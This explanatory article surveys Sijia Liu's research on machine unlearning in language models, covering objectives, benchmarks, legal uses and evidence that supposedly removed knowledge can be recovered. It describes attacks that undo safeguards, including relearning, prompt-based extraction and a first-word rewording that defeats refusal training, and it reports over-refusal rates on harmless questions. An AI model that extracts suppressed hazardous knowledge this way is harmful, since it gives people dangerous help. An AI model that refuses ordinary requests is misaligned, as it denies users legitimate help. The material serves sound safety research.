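# Sijia Liu on machine unlearning as a tool for AI safety and governance

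## What Liu means by machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen data, knowledge or behaviour no longer affects it, while its other abilities stay intact. The computer scientists Cao and Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and it was first applied to privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. If the company has already trained a model on that data, deleting the original file does not change the model. Interest has since shifted to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has also shifted from personal data to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

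Sijia Liu is a Red Cedar Distinguished Associate Professor of computer science and engineering at Michigan State University and an affiliated professor at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The funder Schmidt Sciences lists machine unlearning first among Liu's research topics in its profile, *Sijia Liu*. Liu leads Michigan State's Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML) group. In keeping with the group's name, Liu mostly approaches unlearning by defining a quantity to minimise, and then asks what an attacker could do to the result.

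*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the idea. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025. The paper's positions are shared by fourteen authors, including researchers at IBM, ByteDance, MIT and Stanford, and Liu speaks for himself alone mainly in talks.

### Why deletion is hard

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the word that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and some passages word for word. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, mention social security numbers and the text of the Harry Potter novels as things a model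 might reproduce. Each sentence influences many weights that other sentences also shape, so an engineer can't find and delete it like a row in a database.

The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. This is exact unlearning, and researchers treat it as the standard for judging other methods. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore define unlearning as exact if the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as weights from training on the remaining data alone. Matching a retrained model's answers on a set of test prompts is not enough to meet that definition.

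Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model this way. Retraining costs about as much as the original training, requires the entire original training set, and must be repeated for each new deletion request. Even with enough money, it would be hard to identify which documents to leave out. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may have learned about Harry Potter from the books or from online discussions of them.

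So most research concerns approximate unlearning, which edits the existing weights using less computation than retraining and aims for a similar result. IBM's *Why we're teaching LLMs to forget things* (2024) describes the goal as a model that "behaves as if it never saw the information". Some approximate methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these do not extend to LLMs. Zhang and colleagues note that they require the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight, which is infeasible to compute for a model with billions of weights.

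### The definition and the objective

Liu's definition of machine unlearning has widened. In *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*, Liu (2023) described it as erasing the influence of specific data or classes, for instance to comply with privacy rules. The 2024 paper extends this to model capabilities. The goal there is to efficiently eliminate the influence of specific "unlearning targets", and the capabilities that go with them, without hurting performance on anything else. Liu and colleagues divide this problem into four parts.

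The unlearning target is what must be removed, either the influence of particular data or a model capability. The authors think removing data influence matters more for intellectual property, while removing capabilities matters more for safety. Influence erasure is the removal itself, which in their view requires examining the data behind an unwanted output together with the parts of the model that produce it. Effectiveness depends on the unlearning scope, which separates questions on which the model should change from those on which it should not. Efficiency, the last piece, covers the computation required as well as cases where the developer cannot trace the relevant training data or can access the model only through its inputs and outputs.

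The gold standard, retraining without the targeted data, is hard to apply to the second kind of target. If the goal is to remove a model's ability to help with a bioweapon, it is unclear which data to leave out, since that ability draws on an unknown number of documents, most of them harmless by themselves. Xu and colleagues note that a request to remove a fact or a capability may not identify any training subset, in which case it needs an explicit target and some other reference for comparison.

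In practice a developer needs examples. The forget set represents the target and the retain set represents what should stay as it was. The forget set need not come from the training data at all; Liu and colleagues allow for synthetic examples written to stand for a concept. With both sets in hand, the standard formulation is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

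Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, which the procedure can change, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

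Liu and colleagues use a question about an invented geology author, born in Karachi in 1975, as an illustration. The original model answers "Hina Ameen". Suppose $D_f$ contains this question with "I don't know" as the desired reply, and $D_r$ contains questions about other authors. One edit might bring the forget loss down to 0.2 but leave a retain loss of 1.5, because the model now also muddles the other authors. A gentler edit might give 0.6 and 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the totals are 0.95 and 1.05, so the harsher edit is better. With $\lambda$ at 1, they are 1.7 and 1.5, so the gentler edit is better. The formula doesn't determine $\lambda$, so somebody has to decide how much damage to the model's other answers is acceptable in exchange for the forgetting.

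### Three ways to write the forget loss

Methods differ mostly in $\ell_f$. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark study from Liu's group for a conference in February 2027, sorts twelve methods into three families.

Divergence-driven methods push the model away from its original answers. The crudest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the old answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues showed that the push stays about equally strong after the model has stopped giving the old answers, and the model soon produces gibberish in response to any prompt. They named this failure catastrophic collapse.

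Their repair is negative preference optimization (NPO). It borrows from direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse half, which the forget set supplies. Write $r$ for the probability the model now gives the old answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

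$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiating shows what changes: the push on each example equals that of gradient ascent times $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin alike. With $\beta$ at 1, once the old answer has become a hundred times less likely, the factor has dropped to about 0.02 and the example hardly moves the model any more. As $\beta$ goes to zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

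NPO trains the model not to give certain answers without specifying what it should say instead, and this shows in the outputs. After NPO, the model in the Karachi example replied that the author's name "is not mentioned" and added a stray fragment, "sierpina". Given a passage from a news article, an unlearned model returned a row of commas.

Representation misalignment acts on the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) draws one random direction and trains the model so that the representation of forget-set text at a chosen layer is close to a fixed multiple of that direction. The forget loss is the average of $\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2$, where $M_\theta(x)$ is the representation of text $x$, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ is its scale. Later layers then receive something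 close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. The retain term has to prevent this from happening with ordinary text.

The last family trains the model to refuse. In "I don't know" training, the developer pairs each forget-set question with a rejection and trains on those pairs in the ordinary way, which raises the probability of the rejection. Fan and colleagues call this targeted unlearning because, unlike NPO and RMU, it specifies what the model should say. It is the easiest of the three to explain and seems the furthest from removing anything from the weights.

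### What the benchmarks contain

Three benchmarks come up again and again in this literature, and the split between data and capabilities runs through them.

For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. A researcher trains a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget some, usually 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because no model had seen these invented authors before, the researcher can train a second copy on only the remaining authors and use it as a stand-in for exact unlearning, with a small fraction of the computation that real retraining would take. *MUSE* (2024) applies a similar set-up to news articles and the Harry Potter books, using questions that should not be answerable from general knowledge and whose short answers appear word for word in the text.

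WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark for unlearning capabilities. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected roughly 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (the count differs between versions), at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars. They left out the most dangerous material, since publishing it would help attackers, and asked instead about its precursors, neighbours and components. A model that guesses scores about 25 percent, so the aim is to lower accuracy towards that level without lowering scores on general tests. Li and colleagues caution that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together.

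Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP, partly for its practical relevance and partly because TOFU and MUSE require extra training to plant the target in the model first. That training substantially reduced the models' ability to follow instructions before any unlearning began. WMDP starts from a model as its developer released it, and researchers still use it this way, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). But this leaves no reference model for comparison. Fan and colleagues ran their tests on Meta's Llama 3 and had no second Llama 3 that had never been trained on the hazardous material. For the safety uses that interest Liu most, nobody can therefore measure how far an approximate method falls short of the exact one.

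### Editing and alignment

Model editing is the field closest to unlearning. It changes a particular fact in a model, say the name of a prime minister after an election, while aiming to leave everything else alone. Liu and colleagues grant that the two fields share algorithms and that an edit can serve to erase. They see the difference in the aim, since editing installs a known new answer, while unlearning tries to eliminate the old influence altogether without creating a new answer. The distinction is less clear in their own examples. One of the best-known unlearning experiments replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball" in the text used for further training, which looks a good deal like editing, and Liu and colleagues themselves worry that such substitutions are hard to tell from hallucination. Xu and colleagues offer a more usable rule, that an edit supports a claim of removal only as far as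 somebody has tested for what remains of the old association.

Alignment is harder to distinguish from unlearning, and Liu's statements about the difference are not consistent. Aligning a model means making its output fit human instructions and values. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In 2024 Liu and colleagues presented unlearning as "an alternative aligning method" on grounds of cost. Unlearning can work with only bad answers, which developers can collect cheaply from user complaints and from testers who try to elicit them, whereas good answers often require paid writers.

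In *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the slides for a December 2025 webinar, Liu wrote that unlearning "is different from (safety) alignment" for three reasons. First, unlearning erases the influence of data or knowledge, while alignment shapes responses. Second, alignment depends heavily on curated data that stands in for human values, while unlearning can proceed without supervision. Third, unlearning has to be deep, so that nobody can easily recover what it erased.

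Much of the conflict goes away if "alignment" means a goal in the first statement and a set of training techniques in the second. A developer who wants a model that will not help with a nerve agent can train it to refuse, or can try to remove its knowledge of the chemistry. Both serve the goal, and the difference between them is measurable. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark in six scientific fields, sorted the harmless answers of five models by cause. A small share came from ignorance. In the large majority, the model had the knowledge, but alignment training had kept it from giving a harmful answer. Unlearning can also work against the goal. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used it to remove a model's refusals on one narrow subject, and the model became less aligned in other areas too.

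Some methods that are called unlearning still don't meet the December criteria. Training a model to answer "I don't know" uses supervision to shape its responses, so by those criteria it belongs with alignment, yet Liu's own group lists it among unlearning methods. The 2024 paper likewise illustrates the unlearning of toxic behaviour with a model that replies "I cannot assist you with that topic." *DualOptim+* (2026), by other researchers, goes further and treats safety alignment as "a specialized unlearning task". Its procedure is standard supervised training on a mixture of 2,000 safety instructions (the forget set) and 20,000 general ones (the retain set), so it is hard to see what the word "unlearning" adds.

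The December slides are probably best read as setting a standard, not describing current practice. On this reading, whether a method counts as unlearning depends on what it leaves in the weights, whatever loss it minimises. The 2024 paper's statement that unlearning calls for "deep" modifications to a model already suggested this view. Refusal training is then an attempt at unlearning that may achieve only suppression, which stops a model from showing knowledge it still holds. The same standard applies to NPO and RMU, and a model's ordinary answers cannot show whether a method meets it. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

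## What Liu would use unlearning for, and where its limits are drawn

In the December 2025 slides, Liu compares unlearning to surgery and describes a model's unwanted behaviours as "bugs" that shallow fixes cannot easily reach. Liu's examples include leaked personal data, copyright violations, and help with bioweapons, cyberattacks or suicide. In each case someone has to decide how much the model should forget, and much of the criticism of unlearning is about where to set that limit.

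### Unlearning scope and its hard cases

Liu and colleagues want researchers to test hard cases just inside and just outside the boundary of the unlearning scope, in addition to easy cases far from it. In an easy test, a model that has unlearned an invented geologist should fail to name her but still give the capital of France correctly.

Inside the scope, the hard cases are questions that look unlike the forget set but draw on the same knowledge. Paraphrases are the simplest. Multi-step questions are harder to anticipate because the forgotten fact is only an intermediate step. For example, answering "What is the main language of the country where this author was born?" requires knowing the author's birthplace. Liu and colleagues also warn that unlearning with English examples does not guarantee the same result in other languages.

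Outside the scope, the hard cases are topics closely related to what the model should forget. Their example is a model that should forget economics but keep econometrics, the statistical methods economists apply to data. A standard econometrics exercise estimates how much an extra year of school adds to wages, which is hard to understand without the concept of a labour market. Facts also imply one another, so deleting a fact does little good if the model can still infer it from what remains.

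### Copyright and orders to destroy a model

Liu's legal argument starts from algorithmic disgorgement, in which a regulator orders a company to destroy a model because the company had no right to the training data. Liu and colleagues call unlearning "a viable alternative" because the company could remove the effect of the illegal data and keep the rest of the model. Their main example is a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, brought against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. In their account, the FTC called for the destruction of a weight-loss app whose underlying model contained children's health information.

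The FTC (2022) gives a different account. WW marketed the app, Kurbo, to children as young as eight and used it to record their food, activity and weight, allegedly without parental permission. The settlement required WW to delete the data it had illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million. The FTC did not announce any order to destroy the app, and the settlement limited how long WW could keep children's data in future. There may not have been a model to destroy either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), noted that the FTC had neither alleged that Kurbo trained algorithms on the data nor identified any affected model.

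An earlier case, involving the photo storage app Everalbum, fits the argument better. In 2021 the FTC required the company to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos without their express consent. Even there, unlearning might not have preserved much, because little would remain of a model built mostly from unlawful photos once their influence was removed. Unlearning makes most sense as an alternative to deletion when the unlawful data is a small part of a huge training set, as it often would be with a language model. Both cases concern privacy, so they offer little guidance on copyright.

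Some legal scholars support a cautious version of the idea. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose matching the remedy to the harm, with options ranging from targeted unlearning to destruction of the whole model. They also warn against accepting an incomplete technical fix in place of accountability. Unlearning has not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions, according to *Machine Unlearning*, an undated note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

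For copyright, the first obstacle is data attribution, which means tracing an output back to the training documents responsible. Liu and colleagues name three ways a chatbot can leak Harry Potter material: from books in its training data, from online discussions in that data, or from documents it looks up while answering. If the passage came from a search result, changing the model's weights would not help.

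If the books were in the training data, a developer could at least look for them. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarise a July 2025 meeting where experts thought it possible to train a classifier to find every chunk of the first Harry Potter book in a training set. Doing this for every copyrighted text would be less feasible. The best-known Harry Potter experiment avoided the problem because its target was all Harry Potter content, wherever the model had learned it.

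That target doesn't match the law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, explains that US copyright protects expression but not the ideas or facts in it, and permits some copying, for example in parody and criticism. A model that had forgotten everything about Harry Potter would lose lawful uses along with unlawful ones. Infringement also depends on whether an output is "substantially similar" to the original. Courts judge this case by case and no formula captures it, so a developer has no obvious quantity to put into the forget loss.

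Exact unlearning also would not necessarily prevent infringing outputs. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Mickey Mouse appeared in the training set only in personal photographs, such as those taken at Disney World, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey. This is better evidence than most in the debate because CommonCanvas is a real model that was never trained on the unlicensed images.

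Bogen and colleagues reject a legal defence that faces the same difficulty, in which a company accused of copying retrains its model without the plaintiff's work and shows that the new model still produces a similar picture. Other copies and derivative works may remain in the training data, and two models trained on identical data can give quite different outputs for the same prompt.

### Privacy and the right to be forgotten

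Although privacy law gave rise to the field, Liu's papers discuss it only briefly. Liu and colleagues devote one short passage to stopping models from leaking memorised personal information. They mention the right to be forgotten in the history of unlearning, and again in a closing list of matters that regulation needs to address. The abstract of a 2025 talk, in the University of Florida's *Seminar* listing, describes unlearning as "increasingly vital for regulatory compliance" but names no law. Liu does not argue in any of these that approximate unlearning would satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

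Article 17 of the GDPR sets out the right to be forgotten, with exceptions. Bogen and colleagues say it is still up for debate whether the article applies to trained models as well as to stored data, though computer scientists often assume it does. If it does, retraining is hard to fit within the deadlines in such laws. California's privacy act, for example, gives a business 45 days to respond, extendable to 90. These deadlines are the practical case for a faster method, and even sceptics give that case some weight. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy and legal compliance the most viable application of unlearning, because the target is specific, identifiable data.

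Even when data can be identified, its boundaries can be unclear. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a man's request to remove his pictures from an image generator's training set includes family photos, or photos in which he stands in the background. The boundaries are no clearer in text, where people write the same address in many ways and two harmless sentences can combine to reveal a private fact. In an example from Gray and Smith, one document mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another that John's house is in Washington, so a model could work out where Lucy will be.

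Bogen and colleagues' main objection is that deleting data and preventing a model from revealing information are different goals. Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her records. If she objects that the company used them without her consent, retraining the model without them may be enough, even if it can still infer things about her from other people's data. If she is afraid that the model will reveal an illness, retraining may not protect her, because someone could type in her age and address and the model might infer her health from the records of similar people.

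In some cases, hiding the information may be enough. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google should remove certain links from search results in member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Liu wants "deep" forgetting, which could go further than a privacy rule requires, yet in other cases still fail to protect the person. Filtering is easier, and the experts at the July 2025 meeting agreed that most companies relied on it to keep unwanted information from users and were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning.

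### Hazardous knowledge

The safety argument for unlearning is that a clever prompt can get a model to stop refusing but can't extract knowledge the model lacks. Liu and colleagues therefore list instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the things a model should forget. The case is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Bogen and colleagues note, such a model does not by itself come with the filters a company can build around its own chatbot. Any protection the developer wants to guarantee has to be in the weights.

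A few pieces of information, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough for a developer to delete outright, but most are not. Bogen and colleagues observe that a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and removing that whole subject would be far too broad. Barez and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing knowledge, which tends to be local, like a single fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model might rebuild a software exploit from basic programming concepts even after its developer has removed every description of it.

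The same knowledge also has good uses. Security professionals need the details of a vulnerability to fix it, and a model that doesn't understand vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid similar ones elsewhere. Experts at the meeting that Gray and Smith describe said unlearning information about bioweapons could also make a system worse at science in general, and perhaps even at writing essays.

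Users can also supply the forgotten material themselves by pasting it into a prompt. Bogen and colleagues point out that the model can then reason about it much as before. WMDP's multiple-choice questions do not test for this. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxin may need only an explanation of one ordinary reaction, which no sensible forget set would include.

The strength of these objections is hard to judge because they rest more on argument than on measurement. Barez and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model that has unlearned weapons knowledge may develop new synthesis routes that are harder to detect, but they cite no experiment for this. Their point about recombination is more convincing, and it probably gets stronger as models get better at reasoning, since they then need fewer pieces of knowledge. Partial removal can still be useful, because making a weapon takes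 many steps and a model that has lost several of them is less help to a beginner. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, but they deny that it can guarantee anything about how people use the outputs that remain.

### Harmful behaviour, bias and hallucination

Liu and colleagues would also have models unlearn toxic and discriminatory replies, stereotypes about gender and professions, false statements, and hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in the training data. Their argument that bad answers are cheaper to collect than good ones applies mainly to these uses. It is plausible, but they give no figures for the saving, and the usual methods still need a retain set of acceptable examples.

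The argument is also stronger for toxicity than for hallucination. Training a model away from one wrong answer does not teach it the right one, and most questions have many wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest a narrower use, unlearning the false data behind widely shared misconceptions. That seems more promising, though the developer would first have to find the data, as in the Harry Potter case.

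The scope of unlearning is especially vague for bias. A model should not assume that a nurse is a woman, but it should be able to report what share of nurses are women. Barez and colleagues doubt that targeted removal can reliably correct a model's values, because they think values emerge from its knowledge and capabilities as a whole.

Liu's group has experimental evidence for one advantage of unlearning over ordinary safety training. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Developers often make such models safer by training them on harmful questions paired with refusals and harmless questions paired with answers. Chen and colleagues found an accidental pattern in the wording of one such training set, VLGuard. More than 80 percent of the harmless questions began with "what", while "share" appeared only in harmful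 ones. A model could therefore learn to refuse based on the first word.

To test this, they rewrote harmful questions to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They made three "What" versions of each harmful question and counted the attack as successful if any version drew an unsafe answer. Each harmless question got one "Share" version. The table gives results on VLGuard for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The last column is accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about images.

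| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, "What" wording | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, "Share" wording | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 77.3% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 77.0% |

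On the original wording, refusal training looks nearly perfect. After the change of wording, it fails on more than half of the harmful questions and refuses almost all of the harmless ones. Paraphrases without "What" had little effect, so the word itself matters. The two unlearning methods still do much better after the change, though they lower general accuracy by between one and two points. On a second dataset, SPA-VL, refusal training gave somewhat fewer unsafe answers than unlearning did before the attack (14.3 percent against about 18), but more after it (37.7 percent against 22.6 for RMU and 24.2 for NPO). It also refused 69 percent of that dataset's harmless questions in their original wording, against less than 20 percent for unlearning.

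Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to labels. NPO and RMU push the model away from harmful material without training it to copy a refusal, so it does not learn to link refusal with a particular first word. Liu cites this result in the December slides as a reason to distinguish unlearning from alignment. The advantage is real, but the experiment favours unlearning because the attack exploits a flaw in one dataset's refusals. Balancing the first words in VLGuard might have removed much of the problem, but Chen and colleagues did not compare unlearning with refusal training on such a version. The gap was far smaller under a different attack, which adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the question. The model then gave unsafe answers 5.5 percent of the time after refusal training, 3.9 percent after NPO and 2.3 percent after RMU.

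The unlearned models often gave irrelevant replies to harmful questions instead of refusing them. With the original wording, the refusal-trained model refused 99.8 percent of harmful questions, while the RMU model refused only 4.8 percent and gave irrelevant replies to 94 percent. NPO was about evenly split between refusals and irrelevant replies. Chen and colleagues count an irrelevant reply as safe. That is reasonable for a question about explosives, but someone asking about suicide, one of Liu's own examples, would be better served by a refusal that offers help. Irrelevant replies also don't establish that the harmful knowledge is gone, because RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of a forbidden subject, and that alone could produce them.

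### What the scope caveat concedes

Liu and colleagues admit that the exact scope of a target can be difficult to determine, and that part of the challenge is deciding which abilities a model should keep. This concedes much of the critics' case. An algorithm cannot find the line between economics and econometrics if nobody can say where it is, and the same goes for the line between toxic molecules and high school chemistry. Bogen and colleagues tell policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", and Liu and colleagues do not promise one in the 2024 paper. Two of Liu's co-authors also contributed to the critics' papers. Stephen Casper gave feedback on the paper by Barez and colleagues and helped to edit it, and Sanmi Koyejo is a co-author of Bogen and colleagues.

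However, the caveat does not cover everything. Liu and colleagues treat the boundary as hard to draw, while Barez and colleagues think that even a well-drawn boundary may fail because the model can infer the removed knowledge from what it retains. Liu and colleagues call for sharper definitions of scope, better benchmarks and more robust methods, for capabilities as well as data, whereas Barez and colleagues would look for specific cases in which unlearning can remove data and develop other approaches for controlling capabilities.

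## Hiding knowledge and removing it

Even if a developer chooses a sensible unlearning target and the model fails every question about it, the knowledge may still be in the weights. In the December 2025 slides, Liu illustrates this with a story about a mother who asks her son to take the rubbish out to the bin. He thinks the bin is too far away, so he hides the rubbish in his room, and she praises him because the house looks clean. When she later notices a smell, she lets the dog, Max, sniff a small sample of similar rubbish, and Max finds what the son hid.

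Leaving the rubbish in the bedroom stands for suppression, and carrying it out of the house stands for removing the knowledge from the weights. The dog stands for relearning, in which supposedly removed knowledge returns after brief further training on a small amount of related data.

In Liu's other, more realistic example, a model unlearns a table of names and ID numbers, and then answers "I don't know!" when asked for Levi's number. Somebody then trains it a little more on the numbers of two other people, Chongyu and Yihua. Levi does not appear in the new data, yet the model now correctly gives his number, 89231. It is very unlikely to have guessed a five-digit number, so the number must have been in the weights all along.

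### Signs that the knowledge is still there

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ran an experiment with the same logic as the ID number illustration. They gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have unlearned, to use for further training, and then tested the model on other unlearned facts that nobody could infer from the first group. According to the abstract on the site of MATS, a research fellowship programme, this recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

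Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model. A model that had truly forgotten something could then relearn it during the test and appear to have known it all along. They also found that results vary considerably from task to task. Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids the first objection because the attacker's facts do not contain the answers.

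Other researchers have looked for the hidden knowledge inside the model. A model's layers contain neurons, small units that respond to particular kinds of text and influence the model's output. *Erase or Hide?* reports that widely used methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which counteract the target knowledge without removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge.

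A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives more detail. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most questions the model could answer before unlearning. Some methods had in effect added a switch that disrupted the model's calculations when it read text about cybersecurity. Others, including NPO, let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it shortly before the output. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some suppressed answers the most probable again.

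Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without access to the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to make a small Llama model unlearn two of TOFU's invented authors. Several of the resulting models scored above 0.91 on a measure of how closely they resemble a model that never saw those authors. A second language model then wrote and revised prompts to draw out the facts, for instance by asking the unlearned model to play a role. It succeeded in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of attempts, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 percent against the model before unlearning.

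Those figures probably overstate how much the models revealed. An automated judge scored each reply for leaked information, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success, so partial answers could qualify. When the researchers checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. Some prompts were multiple-choice questions or half-finished passages, which may give away part of the answer. The rate for a model never trained on the two authors would be a better baseline than 87.5 percent.

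Plain questions in seven other languages produced only 2.95 percent leakage. That is better than Liu and colleagues' warning about unlearning in English would suggest, though the test covered two fictitious people and one small model.

A model can sometimes reveal supposedly unlearned information without a clever prompt. Researchers often test a model by always taking its most probable next word, but chatbots usually pick among likely words with some randomness. *Leak@k* found that with such random sampling, sensitive information reliably resurfaced under almost all existing unlearning methods.

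### Prompts and filters

Some developers leave the weights unchanged and instead add instructions to the prompt, or put a filter in front of the model that catches questions about the forbidden subject. Liu and colleagues call these methods input-based and acknowledge their appeal, because they need few resources and work even when the developer can only send text to a model and read its replies. They also cite a study in which such methods did about as well as changing the weights.

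Still, Liu and colleagues argue that input-based methods "may not yield genuinely unlearned models". They compare relying on these methods to a mistake in earlier research on images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier. Attackers find the right alteration by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image affects the result. Some defences only obscured the gradient, so standard attacks failed and the classifier looked safe, but other attacks still worked. They expect the same problem with filters, which may block the usual questions but miss unusual ones, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

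*Enabling LLM Unlearning at Inference Time by Decomposing Detection and Intervention*, Chris Liu's thesis proposal at the University of California, Santa Cruz, makes the opposite case. Chris Liu's adviser, Yang Liu, co-authored the 2024 paper, and is probably not the only link to it, since another co-author is Chris Yuhao Liu of the same department, probably the same student. If so, the disagreement is among the paper's own co-authors, because the study it cites in favour of filters was also Chris Yuhao Liu's.

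In the proposal, one component detects whether a question concerns the forgotten content. If it does, another intervenes so that the system behaves like a model that never trained on that content. The three versions act on the numerical form of the prompt, the words of the reply, or the model's reasoning. Chris Liu reports that they match or beat methods that change the weights, run orders of magnitude faster and preserve the model's other abilities. In response to Sijia Liu's caveat, Chris Liu notes that adversarial prompts can also recover content from models whose weights have changed.

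That is a fair reply, since Liu and colleagues themselves cite successful jailbreaks against such models. Gupta and colleagues found some support for Sijia Liu's side. They tested two prompt-based methods alongside the four that change the weights, and the prompt-based methods' forgetting scores fell to near zero as the number of authors to forget grew. But one of those methods puts a few worked examples before each question, the other puts a learned prefix there, and neither uses the separate detection step that Chris Liu proposes.

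A good detector may be enough if a company runs the model on its own servers and does not let customers train it, because customers then cannot carry out a relearning attack. This does not hold for open-weight models, because users have the weights and can train them. Chris Liu argues mainly from the case of hosted services, for which he calls inference-time unlearning "the only practical path". That goes too far, because the company hosting the model can still change its weights. Even if inference-time unlearning works well, it is suppression by design under Sijia Liu's standard.

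### Training against a future attacker

Sijia Liu proposes to make unlearning more robust by assuming, during unlearning, that somebody will later try to undo it. The starting point is the usual objective, a forget loss plus $\lambda$ times a retain loss. Relearning changes the unlearned weights $\theta$ by some amount $\delta$. In the simplest version the attacker wants the exact opposite of what the developer wants, so the attacker picks the $\delta$ that raises the forget loss the most. The developer therefore looks for weights whose forget loss stays low even after the worst small change:

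$$\min_{\theta}\ \left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)\right] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The retain loss omits $\delta$ because the developer is defending the forgetting, not the model's other abilities.

The training program approximates the solution by repeating a cycle. From the current weights, it takes a step of size $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. At that point, it computes the update that would lower the forget loss. It then returns to the original weights and applies that update, together with the usual update for the retain loss. This procedure is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and researchers originally developed it to help models perform well on data they had not seen. Chongyu Fan, Jinghan Jia and others in Liu's group adapted it to unlearning in a paper for the 2025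 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

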